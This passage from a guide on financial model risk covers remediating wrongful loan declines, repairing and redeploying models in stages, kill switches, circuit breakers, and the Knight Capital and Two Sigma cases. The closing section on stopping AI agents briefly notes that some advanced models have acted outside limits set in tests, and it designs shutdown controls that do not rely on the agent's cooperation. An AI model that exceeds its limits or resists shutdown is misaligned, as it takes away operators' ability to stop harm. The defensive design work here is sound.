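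Finally, somebody outside the project has to check that it is complete. The OCC's framework also mentions independent verification, though only as something banks may do. The checker should draw cases from the original 24,000 declines rather than from the project's list of corrected ones, because that list omits anyone the project missed. The checker also needs proof that everyone owed money received it, and should not count an uncashed cheque as compensation.

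### Wells Fargo's mortgage modifications

A firm's first count of wrong decisions can fall well short, as Wells Fargo's did after it wrongly denied mortgage modifications. The error was in conventional software, which overstated attorneys' fees in the foreclosure process and made some borrowers who qualified for a modification appear ineligible.

| Disclosure | Period | Wrongly refused or not offered a modification | Homes foreclosed |
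|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | April 2010 to October 2015 | 625 | About 400 |
| November 2018 | 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018 | 870 | About 545 |

The August figures are from National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo says error cost more people their homes than first thought*, and Fortune (2018) took the November figures from the bank's securities filing. The count of refused borrowers rose by 39 percent in those three months. The bank had corrected the first error in October 2015. But according to *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* by Gibbs Law Group, a law firm that was suing the bank over car insurance, the wider review found related errors that lasted until the bank introduced new controls in April 2018. A search limited to the original error could not have found the people affected by the related ones.

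The bank's count of 870 may still have been too low, because the CFPB later found thousands of wrong denials. The bureau and the bank may have counted different errors, but each published figure was higher than the one before.

Compensation grew in the same way. American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes* reports that the bank set aside $8 million in the second quarter of 2018 and said it might pay more. That averages $12,800 for each of the 625 customers, which is very little for someone who has lost a home. The bank also gave every affected customer a single contact person. By 2022, total compensation for mortgage borrowers, including compensation for miscalculated fees, was at least $195 million.

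IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reports that the bank maintained there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. Some of the 545 borrowers would probably have lost their homes anyway, since some people fall behind again even on easier terms. But nobody can tell which ones, because the refusal took away their chance to try. Since the bank's error created that uncertainty, the bank should compensate each of these borrowers as if the refusal had caused the loss, unless their file clearly shows otherwise.

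## Revising the model and returning it to service

Remediation deals with past decisions, but the lender also has to repair the system that made them. Suppose it suspended the model as soon as it found the misread wages. Rules and staff now handle the applications, but the queue grows by 300 a day, so the lender is under pressure to fix the model quickly.

### Preserving the evidence

Before anyone changes the system, the lender should save a copy of it as it was when it failed. The copy should include everything in a rollback copy, plus the inputs as they arrived, the system's answers, the logs and the record of recent changes. A repair overwrites much of this. Without the copy, developers may be unable to reproduce the fault, and nobody can show later that the repair removed it. Saving the copy shouldn't delay stopping the system.

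The EU's technical standards under DORA require financial firms to store evidence of technology incidents securely, protect records of anomalies against tampering, and log when each anomaly occurred and when they detected it. The same practices are useful when a credit model gives wrong results without obviously failing. The model's developers should be able to read the copy kept as evidence but not alter it, because one of them may have caused the fault. If the lender bought the model, it should immediately ask the supplier for the logs and the exact version number, because the supplier may delete old logs within weeks.

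### Finding the cause

The quickest test is to replay a wrong decision. For example, if the model declined an applicant whose monthly income of $3,030 was recorded as $700, staff enter the correct figure into the saved model and run it again. If the model now approves her, it is sound and the fault lies in the data it received. If it still declines her, they have to look further.

| Cause | Test that points to it | Usual repair |
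|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct inputs produce correct answers | Fix the feed or the code that prepares it |
| Code | A separate calculation from the documented formula gives a different result | Correct the code |
| Design | Inputs and code are right, but the model has misjudged similar cases from the start | Redevelop the model |
| Use outside its purpose | Errors cluster among cases unlike those in the development data | Restrict the use |
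| Changed world | The model judged old cases well and judges similar new ones badly | Recalibrate or retrain |

To test whether a model is being used outside its purpose, the lender needs a record of that purpose. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), a firm's model inventory should include a comparison of intended and actual use. It should also include the model's operating boundaries, roughly the range of data on which developers estimated it. A model built on data from salaried borrowers may misjudge self-employed borrowers even when it works as designed.

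The lender should then correct the suspected cause in a copy of the system and use that copy to rerun the 60 applications wrongly declined in one day. If only 50 are approved, something else is still causing the other ten declines, such as a repair that overlooks people paid every two weeks. This check is worth an afternoon because related errors at Wells Fargo lasted more than two years after the bank corrected the first one.

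There is usually a deeper cause too. At the lender, the employer data arrived in a new format, and the software kept treating every wage as monthly. The lender missed this because nobody tests the income field when a supplier changes its files. If the lender corrects only the conversion, the next format change could cause a similar error. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to have a root-cause analysis process that looks for such systemic causes.

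### Choosing the smallest sufficient change

The lender's best repair is to convert weekly wages correctly and leave the model unchanged. Six methods are available when the fault is in the model or a proper repair will take time. The times below are rough estimates for a firm of this size.

| Method | Speed | Reach | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Hours to days | All outputs, or those for one group | It hides the fault and outlasts it |
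| Moved threshold | Minutes to hours | Applicants near the threshold | Wrong estimates remain in prices and loss forecasts |
| Recalibration | Days to weeks | All estimates, but not their order | It may fit a passing shock |
| Retraining | Weeks | Any decision may change | The model may learn from faulty data |
| Redevelopment | Months | Everything, including the inputs | Nobody has used the new design live |
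| Rollback | Minutes to hours, with a tested copy | Everything changed since the saved version | Old faults return |

An overlay and a change of threshold can have the same effect on lending. If the lender uses an overlay to lower every estimate by one percentage point, or raises the threshold from 8 to 9 percent, an applicant with an estimated risk of 8.5 percent gets the loan either way. But the loss forecast will use 7.5 percent with the overlay and 8.5 percent with the new threshold. The lender should therefore use an overlay when the estimates are wrong, and move the threshold when the estimates are right but it wants to take more or less risk.

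Recalibration adjusts the level of the estimates while leaving the order of applicants unchanged. Suppose the model expected 4 percent of borrowers to default and 6 percent did. A common method is to multiply everyone's odds of default by the same factor, here about 1.53 (the odds at 6 percent divided by the odds at 4 percent). An applicant whose old estimate was 6 percent now has an estimate of 8.9 percent and no longer gets a loan. Everyone whose old estimate was between about 5.4 and 8 percent moves from approval to decline. Recalibration would not help the applicants with misread wages, because the model puts them in the wrong order and recalibration doesn't change that order.

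Retraining keeps the model's design but lets the algorithm set the parameters again from newer cases. This could make the lender's problem worse. During the faulty month, the lender approved about 1,980 weekly-paid applicants while recording less than a quarter of their true income. Most will repay, and a model trained on these records may learn that someone on $700 a month is a good risk. It would then lend to people who actually earn $700. Developers therefore have to correct or remove that month's records before retraining.

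Rollback is attractive because it needs no new work, but at Knight Capital a hurried rollback made the losses worse.

Small changes to a model are easier to test and undo, but a team that patches the same model every few months may be avoiding a redevelopment that the model needs.

### How a temporary overlay becomes permanent

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses the term "post-model adjustments" for overlays, model overrides and other changes to model outputs. In *PS6/23*, its response to the consultation on its model risk management principles, the PRA acknowledged that these adjustments are an important tool for managing risk and allowed for proportionality.

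A bank that adjusts for a weakness in a model should meet fairly strict conditions. For important models, senior management should support the adjustment and someone with the right level of authority should approve it. Reports used for decisions should show results with and without it. An independent reviewer should check its data and reasoning, whether it still fits the portfolio, and whether the underlying weakness needs repair. The documents should state when the bank will reduce or remove the adjustment, and how long it can be used before triggering validation and repair. If the bank keeps adjusting for the same weakness, it should consider recalibrating or redeveloping the model.

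Overlays stay in place because they stop the errors that would prompt a repair. Suppose a different fault makes all the lender's estimates one point too high, and an overlay takes one point off. The errors and the alarm stop, and the developers move to a project with a deadline. Six months later, a new team recalibrates the model and corrects the original fault without knowing about the overlay. The overlay still takes one point off, so every estimate is now one point too low. Applicants with a true risk of 8.5 percent are estimated at 7.5 percent and get loans, and the lender may not notice until it has seen a year of defaults.

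Showing results with and without the overlay would probably have prevented this, because the new team would have seen both figures. An expiry date also helps, but the overlay shouldn't switch off automatically on that date, because the old error would return overnight. It is safer to require the risk function to renew the overlay, and to send the model for validation after the second renewal. The PRA expects triggers for prolonged use but sets no maximum period, so a bank could formally comply with a trigger of five years.

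### Changes to a bought language model

Suppose the lender also buys a language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, and uses it to read incomes from payslips. The lender can't retrain the model but can change what surrounds it.

A change to the prompt (the written instructions) takes minutes but may affect every answer. If staff add "convert weekly wages to monthly", the system may also convert payslips that already show a monthly total. A filter is more predictable. It could hold back any income figure that differs by more than 20 percent from the payments into the applicant's bank account, and send the case to staff. This limits the effect of the error but doesn't fix its cause, and it gives staff more cases to review. If the system looks up documents such as the lending policy before answering, the fault may be an outdated copy. Replacing that copy affects only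 the answers that use it, provided someone also deletes the old file from the search index.

Switching to a new version of the model affects more of the system than any other change, so staff have to test every prompt and filter again. The supplier may also withdraw the old version, after which the firm can no longer roll back to it. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, one successful test proves little. If the system misreads a particular payslip in 5 percent of attempts, a single test will miss the problem 95 percent of the time, and 20 tests will still miss it about 36 percent of the time.

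An improvement in one system can also harm another that uses its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarms on the ward. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate, but the alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. Similarly, if a new version of the payslip reader reported income after tax instead of before, the credit model would underestimate applicants' income. The lender should therefore test the payslip reader and the credit model together.

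### When a change restarts approval

Whether a change to a model needs full approval should depend on its effect rather than how much code it alters, because even a one-line repair can change many decisions. The PRA expects banks to write down criteria for this and to review changes more thoroughly the more material they are. For a material change, testing should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes.

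The lender could treat a change as material if, on a stored day of 2,000 applications, it alters more than 40 answers or moves any group's approval rate by more than five points. New inputs and new uses would always count as material. The lender should add up all changes since the last full approval, because otherwise a team could split a large change into ten small ones. The wage repair is material by this standard because it changes 60 answers and raises the approval rate of weekly-paid applicants from 33 to 63 percent.

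The EU AI Act uses a different test, which is whether a change is a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after launch that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that the system meets those requirements. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that a system changed in this way counts as new and should undergo a new assessment, unless it is a learning system and the provider determined and assessed the changes in advance. A bank that substantially modifies a credit model it bought becomes the model's provider and takes on all the provider's duties.

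Many ordinary changes fall in between. Schnurr's examples, all for a recruitment tool, are retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's own settings, and the supplier replacing the underlying language model. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on how to classify such changes. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series. The paper is still a careful account of the law, and it argues for clearer criteria more than for lighter ones.

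General EU product guidance, which Schnurr uses as a comparison, treats software repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. It also lets a firm skip tests on parts that a modification doesn't change. The lender's wage repair is probably maintenance, since it returns the system to the state that the provider assessed. Retraining probably doesn't count as maintenance if the new model approves noticeably fewer older applicants. Providers can avoid some repeat assessments by describing planned changes broadly at the start, but a very broad description would make the first assessment less meaningful.

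### Approving an emergency change

The DORA standards let a firm make an emergency change before approving it, provided the firm has safeguards for such changes and documents, assesses and approves the change afterwards. For all changes, the people who approve must be independent of those who request or carry them out, and the firm must have a way to abort a change or recover from a failed one.

A sensible emergency procedure for the lender needs two people: a developer who makes the change and someone from the risk function who approves it by phone. They first run a few hundred stored applications through the changed system, which takes perhaps an hour. The full review follows within five working days, and if the change fails, the lender undoes it.

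The emergency procedure should be open only to changes that reduce harm, such as narrowing what a system may do. A team that wants to add a feature before the end of the quarter should go through normal approval. The lender should also count how often staff use the emergency procedure. If 12 of the year's 40 changes went through it, either normal approval takes too long or staff have learned to avoid it.

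The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also says that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The lender can rarely claim such urgency for the model as a whole when it has a working fallback.

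### Two Sigma: known weaknesses and unauthorised changes

A case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against Two Sigma in January 2025 shows what happens without these controls. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to decide which securities to buy and sell for its clients. According to the SEC's press release, carried by Mondo Visione, employees knew by March 2019 that some models had vulnerabilities that could reduce clients' returns. The firm didn't address them until August 2023.

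In the meantime, Two Sigma had no written policies to deal with the weaknesses, and it failed to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, it made investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made. It voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to $90 million in civil penalties. Investment Executive quotes Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's acting head of enforcement, as saying that "doing nothing for years is not the answer", and reports that Two Sigma neither admitted nor denied the findings.

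The SEC later took action against the employee, Jian Wu, too. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he manipulated the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. He also faces criminal charges. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports the allegation that, when the firm uncovered the scheme, he changed the models' parameters again to hide his earlier changes. These claims are accusations, not court findings.

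The changes at Two Sigma were deliberate, but an honest developer who adjusts a parameter without telling anyone can do similar damage. A simple control for both is software that compares the live parameters with the approved copy every night and reports any difference to someone outside the development team. This wouldn't have removed the weaknesses the firm already knew about, which needed an owner, a deadline, and a rule for restricting the models if the deadline was missed.

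### Returning in stages

The lender has now repaired the wage conversion, and an independent validator has rerun the faulty month's applications. The revised system first runs alongside the fallback. It receives every live application, but its answers go only to the people who check them. Loan officers shouldn't see these answers before making their own decisions.

Running the revised model in the background puts no applicant at risk, but it doesn't test the payouts or the letters. To test those, the lender needs to let the model make live decisions on a small, random share of applications. If the lender picked easy cases instead, the results would look better than they should.

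At 5 percent, the revised model decides 100 applications a day. The original fault made 60 of 2,000 answers wrong, or 3 percent, and the chance of seeing it at least once is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^cases

With a 3 percent error rate, the lender needs 99 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, so one day is just enough. It needs 152 cases for a 99 percent chance.

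This assumes that a sound system makes no mistakes. If ordinary slips, such as typing errors, already cause wrong declines in 0.5 percent of applications, one error is only weak evidence that the old fault remains. In 300 cases, the lender should expect one or two errors from a repaired system and nine from one that still has the fault. If it sets the limit at five errors, a system with the old fault will reach it about 95 percent of the time and a sound system about 2 percent of the time. The 5 percent stage should therefore last three days.

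The checkers have to compare incomes with the payslips. If they noticed only 40 percent of the errors, the old fault would reach the limit less than a third of the time. They need to read all of the roughly 40 daily declines, and also a few approvals in case the repair overshoots and treats monthly wages as weekly. They should also look at the cause of each error. A partial repair that still wrongly declines ten people a day would stay under the limit, but 300 cases would include at least one of those people about 78 percent of the time.

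The whole return could look like this, with two days for the repair and separate staff for the checks:

| Stage | Applications the revised model decides | Condition for the next stage | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, 2 days | None | Known wrong declines become approvals, and the validator agrees | 600 |
| Unseen run, 1 day | None | Staff can explain 50 random disagreements with the fallback | 900 |
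| First live stage, 3 days | 5 percent | Fewer than five wrong declines in 300 cases, none from a misread wage | 1,680 |
| Second live stage, 1 day | 25 percent | Over 48 percent of weekly-paid applicants approved; payouts and letters match the decisions | 1,780 |
| Full return | 100 percent | Daily checks continue | Falls by 500 a day |

The 48 percent figure is halfway between the 63 percent approval rate expected of a sound model and the faulty model's 33 percent. About 50 weekly-paid applicants take part that day, which is enough to distinguish a sound model from the faulty one.

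If the system fails a condition, its applications go back to the fallback, and the lender starts again from the repair. Managers will want to skip a stage, because the queue passes 1,500 on the sixth day and the lender then breaks its promise to answer within three days. Adding two loan officers, who decide 50 cases a day between them, is a better solution than shortening the test, because it would keep the queue at 1,430 or less.

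Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a European lender also has to settle whether the revised model needs a new conformity assessment before the first live stage, because the model will then be deciding on 100 real applicants a day.

After the model fully returns to service, the lender should keep rechecking 20 declines a day and keep the fallback ready for at least a month. None of the stages can show whether the new borrowers repay, so the lender should compare their defaults with the model's estimates a year later.

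## Shutting a system down in an emergency

The lender took 40 minutes to decide to stop its system in the invented rehearsal. In live use, the fault would have harmed about four more applicants in that time. A system that trades securities or sends payments can lose millions in 40 minutes, so its operators have to stop it without waiting to understand the fault.

### The sequence of an emergency stop

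An emergency stop has six steps:

1. Stop new actions.
2. Deal with the actions already in progress.
3. Start the fallback.
4. Preserve the logs and the state of the system.
5. Tell the people affected and, where the rules require it, the supervisor.
6. Confirm from outside that the system has stopped.

The operator deals with actions in progress before starting the fallback because otherwise two processes may work on the same case. Suppose the operator stops the credit model while 30 applications are in progress. Twelve have no score yet, ten have a score but the lender hasn't told the applicant, and eight have an approval and are waiting in the payout system. The first 22 can go straight to the staff queue. But if staff receive the other eight as new applications while the payout system still holds them, some people could get the loan twice. Someone has to freeze those eight payouts, check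 each one, then release it or hand it to staff.

Some evidence, such as the list of cases in progress or an agent's current plan, disappears when a computer shuts down. If the firm can cut the system's outgoing connections within seconds, it should do that first and leave the isolated system running until someone has copied its memory. If it can't, it should switch the system off and accept the loss of evidence. Staff should also turn off automatic log deletion and stop the system from learning from new data.

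The call centre and the brokers need to know first, because customers will ask them questions within minutes. The message should cover what has stopped, since when, what customers can do in the meantime and when the next update will come. It should leave out the cause until the firm is sure of it. Someone other than the operator should make these calls and note the time of each step, because some reporting deadlines are set in hours, such as the 36-hour rule for US banks.

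A control panel that shows "off" confirms only that somebody sent the command. The operator can confirm that the model has stopped by checking the payment system and the mail server, which receive its output. At 200 applications an hour, the model normally gives about 33 answers in ten minutes, so ten minutes without an answer is convincing evidence that it has stopped. If only two applications normally arrive in an hour, about 14 percent of hours will pass with none by chance, so the operator can submit a test application and see whether it reaches the staff queue.

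An hour after shutting down a model, the operator should check again that it is still off. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that financial systems often run on several sites and restart automatically after a failure. These features keep a service available, but they may also bring back a model that the operator has stopped.

### Where to cut

An operator can cut a system off at several places. The times below are rough estimates for a firm that has prepared the switch.

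| Place to cut | Time | What may continue | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, such as automatic declines | Seconds | Every other function | Small, if the fault is really there |
| Incoming cases | Seconds to minutes | Cases already inside | New customers wait |
| Power to act (letters, payouts, orders) | Seconds | Calculations that reach nobody | Finished decisions pile up |
| Credentials | Seconds to an hour | Sessions the system opened earlier | Other systems with the same login stop too |
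| Model service | Seconds to minutes | Queued tasks and fixed rules | Every product that uses the model loses it |
| Whole platform | Minutes to hours | Copies at other sites | Unrelated services stop, perhaps including the fallback |

Removing the system's power to act is usually the best first step. This prevents further harm before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and staff can still study the fault because the model keeps running. It fails if the system can act through a route that nobody listed, such as a second connection to the payout system.

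Shutting off a single function disrupts customers least, but the operator has to know where the fault is. Blocking new cases works well for a model that answers in seconds but badly for a claims system that takes two days per case. At 500 claims a day, that system already has about 1,000 in progress, and it will still process them incorrectly.

An AI system proves its identity to other systems with credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. Many tokens stay valid until they expire, even after the firm has closed the account that obtained them. A system that sends four payments a minute using a one-hour token could send up to 240 more after the operator believes it has stopped. With five-minute tokens, the maximum is 20. It's safer still if the payment system can reject a token immediately.

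Stopping the model service can also cause problems in software that depends on it. A program that gets no answer may send out mistaken refusals, repeat its request thousands of times, or switch to a backup copy of the model with the same fault.

Shutting down the whole platform is the last resort. A-Team Insight warns that trading systems, settlement, risk calculations and compliance archives may share one infrastructure, so a shutdown can harm customers who had nothing to do with the incident. It also describes an amendment that UK members of parliament have tabled to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would allow regulations giving a minister last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or of AI systems in them. The government had not endorsed the amendment at the time of writing. Such an order could stop a system that runs only in the UK, but a distributed one could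 keep running abroad. Banks would also need to know whether their fallback runs in a data centre that a minister could order shut down.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask banks about kill switches during routine examinations. A useful answer would state where in the system the switch acts, how long the shutdown takes and what keeps running afterwards.

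### Feature flags and circuit breakers

A feature flag is a setting that turns a particular function in live software on or off. The lender could have one for automatic declines. When the operator turns the flag off, the software sends every decline to staff, and nobody has to write or install new code. A flag is therefore one of the fastest and most selective kinds of kill switch.

Flags fail for mundane reasons. Some software reads its flags only at start-up, so a change does nothing until someone restarts the software. Other software keeps a copy of the setting for several minutes, so a change takes effect late. If the service that stores the flags breaks down, the software uses a default value, which should be "off" for anything that could do irreversible harm. The lender can find these problems by turning the flag off on a quiet morning and timing how long automatic declines continue.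 A problem that is harder to notice is that servers may hold different versions of the code, so the same flag does different things on each. Comparing the code on all servers every night would reveal this.

A circuit breaker automatically blocks requests when its count crosses the limit. As with an electrical switch, it is closed when requests can pass through and open when they are blocked. Many breakers let a few trial requests through after a pause and close again if these succeed. This works for a database that was briefly overloaded, but a few trials will usually miss a fault that affects 3 percent of cases, so only a person should be able to close the breaker on a system that makes loans or payments.

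What a circuit breaker counts matters more than how it works. An ordinary breaker counts technical failures, such as unanswered requests. The misread wages would never have tripped one, because the credit model answered every request promptly.

For payments, the firm can choose limits that cap its loss:

largest loss before the breaker opens = payments allowed × largest payment allowed

Suppose an insurer's claims agent usually makes 40 payments an hour, or about seven in ten minutes. The breaker opens after 20 payments in any ten minutes, and no payment may exceed $5,000, so the insurer can lose at most $100,000 in a sudden burst. If claims arrive independently, 20 payments in ten minutes would hardly ever happen by chance. A hailstorm might cause that many, so a person has to be able to check the payments and close the breaker again.

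This limit does not stop a slower fault. An agent that makes 19 wrong payments every ten minutes never opens the breaker and can pay out $5.7 million in a ten-hour day. The insurer therefore needs a daily limit too. It should also count all its agents' payments together, because ten agents could each stay under their own limit.

### Kill functions and pre-trade controls in securities trading

Algorithmic trading, in which programs place or manage orders to buy and sell securities, is the oldest regulated case of emergency shutdown for automated decisions. EU law requires a way to cancel orders that a firm has already sent, while US law focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the exchange.

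Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses ("kill functionality"). The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, which it needs to know to cancel some orders without cancelling all of them.

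One firm's trading may run on several separate systems. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, answers a question about whether a single button must cancel all orders in all asset classes. It says the firm must be able to pull any or all outstanding orders immediately. A firm with a separate button for each system would presumably have to show that its staff can press them all in time.

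Trading venues provide a second switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to operate their own kill function, which cancels a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to delete them. Venues also use it when the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders. This switch is valuable because it is outside the faulty firm. A lender or insurer has no equivalent unless it arranges one, for example by agreeing with its bank on a phone number it can call to block all outgoing payments.

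Regulation 2017/589 also requires a trading system to disable itself automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Other controls block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and limit the number of messages a firm sends. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

The regulation is also stricter about testing than most of the newer texts on AI. Firms must review and test their continuity arrangements every year, including those for shutting algorithms down. They must also test whether the kill function and other controls still work at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. A firm is most likely to need the kill function when a system is flooding the market with orders, and a slow one will fail under that load.

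The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, for brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or give others that access. The rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access*, requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself above a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The broker must review the controls at least yearly, and its chief executive must certify them.

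Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, but a functioning capital threshold has a similar effect. Once the broker reaches it, the exchange receives no more of the broker's orders, even if nobody has noticed a problem. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and one high enough for the busiest day of the year permits a large loss on an ordinary day.

Neither rule has changed much. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, an entry in a legal database, shows no known changes to the article since it took effect in January 2018. ESMA (2026) published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors in February. It covers pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI, but it does not amend the regulation.

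In the US, Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which requires trading venues to guard against executing trades at prices worse than those on offer elsewhere. The proposal would also amend Rule 15c3-5 to reflect this, and the SEC (2026) invited comments until 17 August. Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 only in an exception for brokers that route orders on an exchange's behalf, so the amendments would probably leave the pre-trade limits unchanged.

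### Why cancelling orders leaves positions behind

An order is an offer to buy or sell. Once another trader accepts it, the trade binds both sides and the kill function can't undo it. A firm's position is the securities it has bought, or has sold and still has to deliver.

Suppose a firm wants to buy 100,000 shares at $50, but its algorithm repeats the order until it has ordered a million. By the time a trader uses the kill function, the firm has bought 600,000 shares. The kill function cancels the orders for the other 400,000, but the firm still owns 500,000 more shares than it wanted, worth $25 million. It will lose $1 million if the price falls by 4 percent before it can sell them, and selling them quickly may cause that fall.

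Stopping a trading algorithm can create a new risk. Some algorithms buy shares in one market and sell a matching contract in another, so that gains on one roughly cancel out losses on the other. If the firm stops the algorithm between the two trades, it is exposed to price changes that the second trade would have offset.

Cancelling orders also doesn't stop the algorithm, which may send new orders while staff cancel the old ones. The firm should first block new orders, then cancel the open ones, and then have a trader manage the position by another route. Article 14 of Regulation 2017/589 covers what Article 12 leaves out. It requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and for managing the remaining orders and positions.

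### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. An order router called SMARS received its customers' orders (parent orders) and sent them to exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

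SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to an earlier place in the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled, but this fault did no harm as long as nothing activated the function.

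In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. The flag activated the new function on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

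The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system at Knight began to send emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of employees by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

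When trading began, the eighth server started sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

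Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening. It appeared in an account that also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, sent no automatic alerts and could not block orders. It also fell behind because there were so many trades, and displayed wrong figures.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left the problem to its technology team, which searched for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The rollback probably seemed sensible because the new code was the most recent change. But customer orders still arrived with the flag set, and without the new code the flag could only activate Power Peg, so the fault spread from one server to the other seven.

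Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors traded at prices they would not otherwise have got. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. By then Knight had merged with another trading company, GETCO.

### What a tested stop would have changed at Knight

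Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. If the position had grown evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted trades instead of $6.65 billion, and a proportionate loss of about $51 million. The loss might have been lower still, because the fault had not yet spread to the other servers and a smaller position is easier to sell.

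Five minutes was a realistic target, since senior staff noticed the position at the opening, but they had no agreed point at which to act. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance "as to when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". A rehearsal with duplicated orders would probably have exposed this gap and the missing limits on the monitoring screen.

An automatic stop would have been much faster. The account where the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that blocked orders. The unwanted position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped SMARS almost at once if it counted trades without delay. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

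A control that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would also have worked, regardless of position size. A kill function that only cancels unexecuted orders would have helped less, because millions of the child orders had already become trades and SMARS would have kept sending new ones.

According to the SEC, a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server, and a procedure for the warning emails could also have prevented the losses. Rehearsing a stop would not have found the server. When Knight restored its old code, it kept sending that code orders that used the flag's new meaning. A firm that saves old versions therefore has to test them with current inputs and settings, because changes to either can make a previously harmless version harmful.

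Knight had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Stopping an AI agent

An exchange has a record of every order a trading firm has open there. An AI agent that reads emails, updates customer files, starts payments and hands work to other agents leaves no such record in one place, so the firm has to create one. According to A-Team Insight, removing an agent's computing power may prevent its next response without stopping the actions it has already started.

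Suppose an insurer shuts down the model behind its claims agent at noon. Several things remain, none of which needs the main agent to be running. Forty payments it scheduled for the afternoon are still queued, and four sub-agents it launched to help with the work are still checking invoices. Its login to the payment system is still valid, and some claims are half finished.

Some advanced models have acted outside the limits set for them in tests, so an emergency shutdown must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The shutdown controls should be in the systems that receive the agent's actions, and the agent should not have permission to change them.

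The insurer should start by making the payment system reject everything from the agent and its sub-agents. To make this possible, each agent needs its own identity, linked to the agent that started it. If the agent uses the claims department's ordinary login, blocking that login also locks out the staff who need to take over. If sub-agents have unrelated logins, someone has to find them one by one while they keep working.

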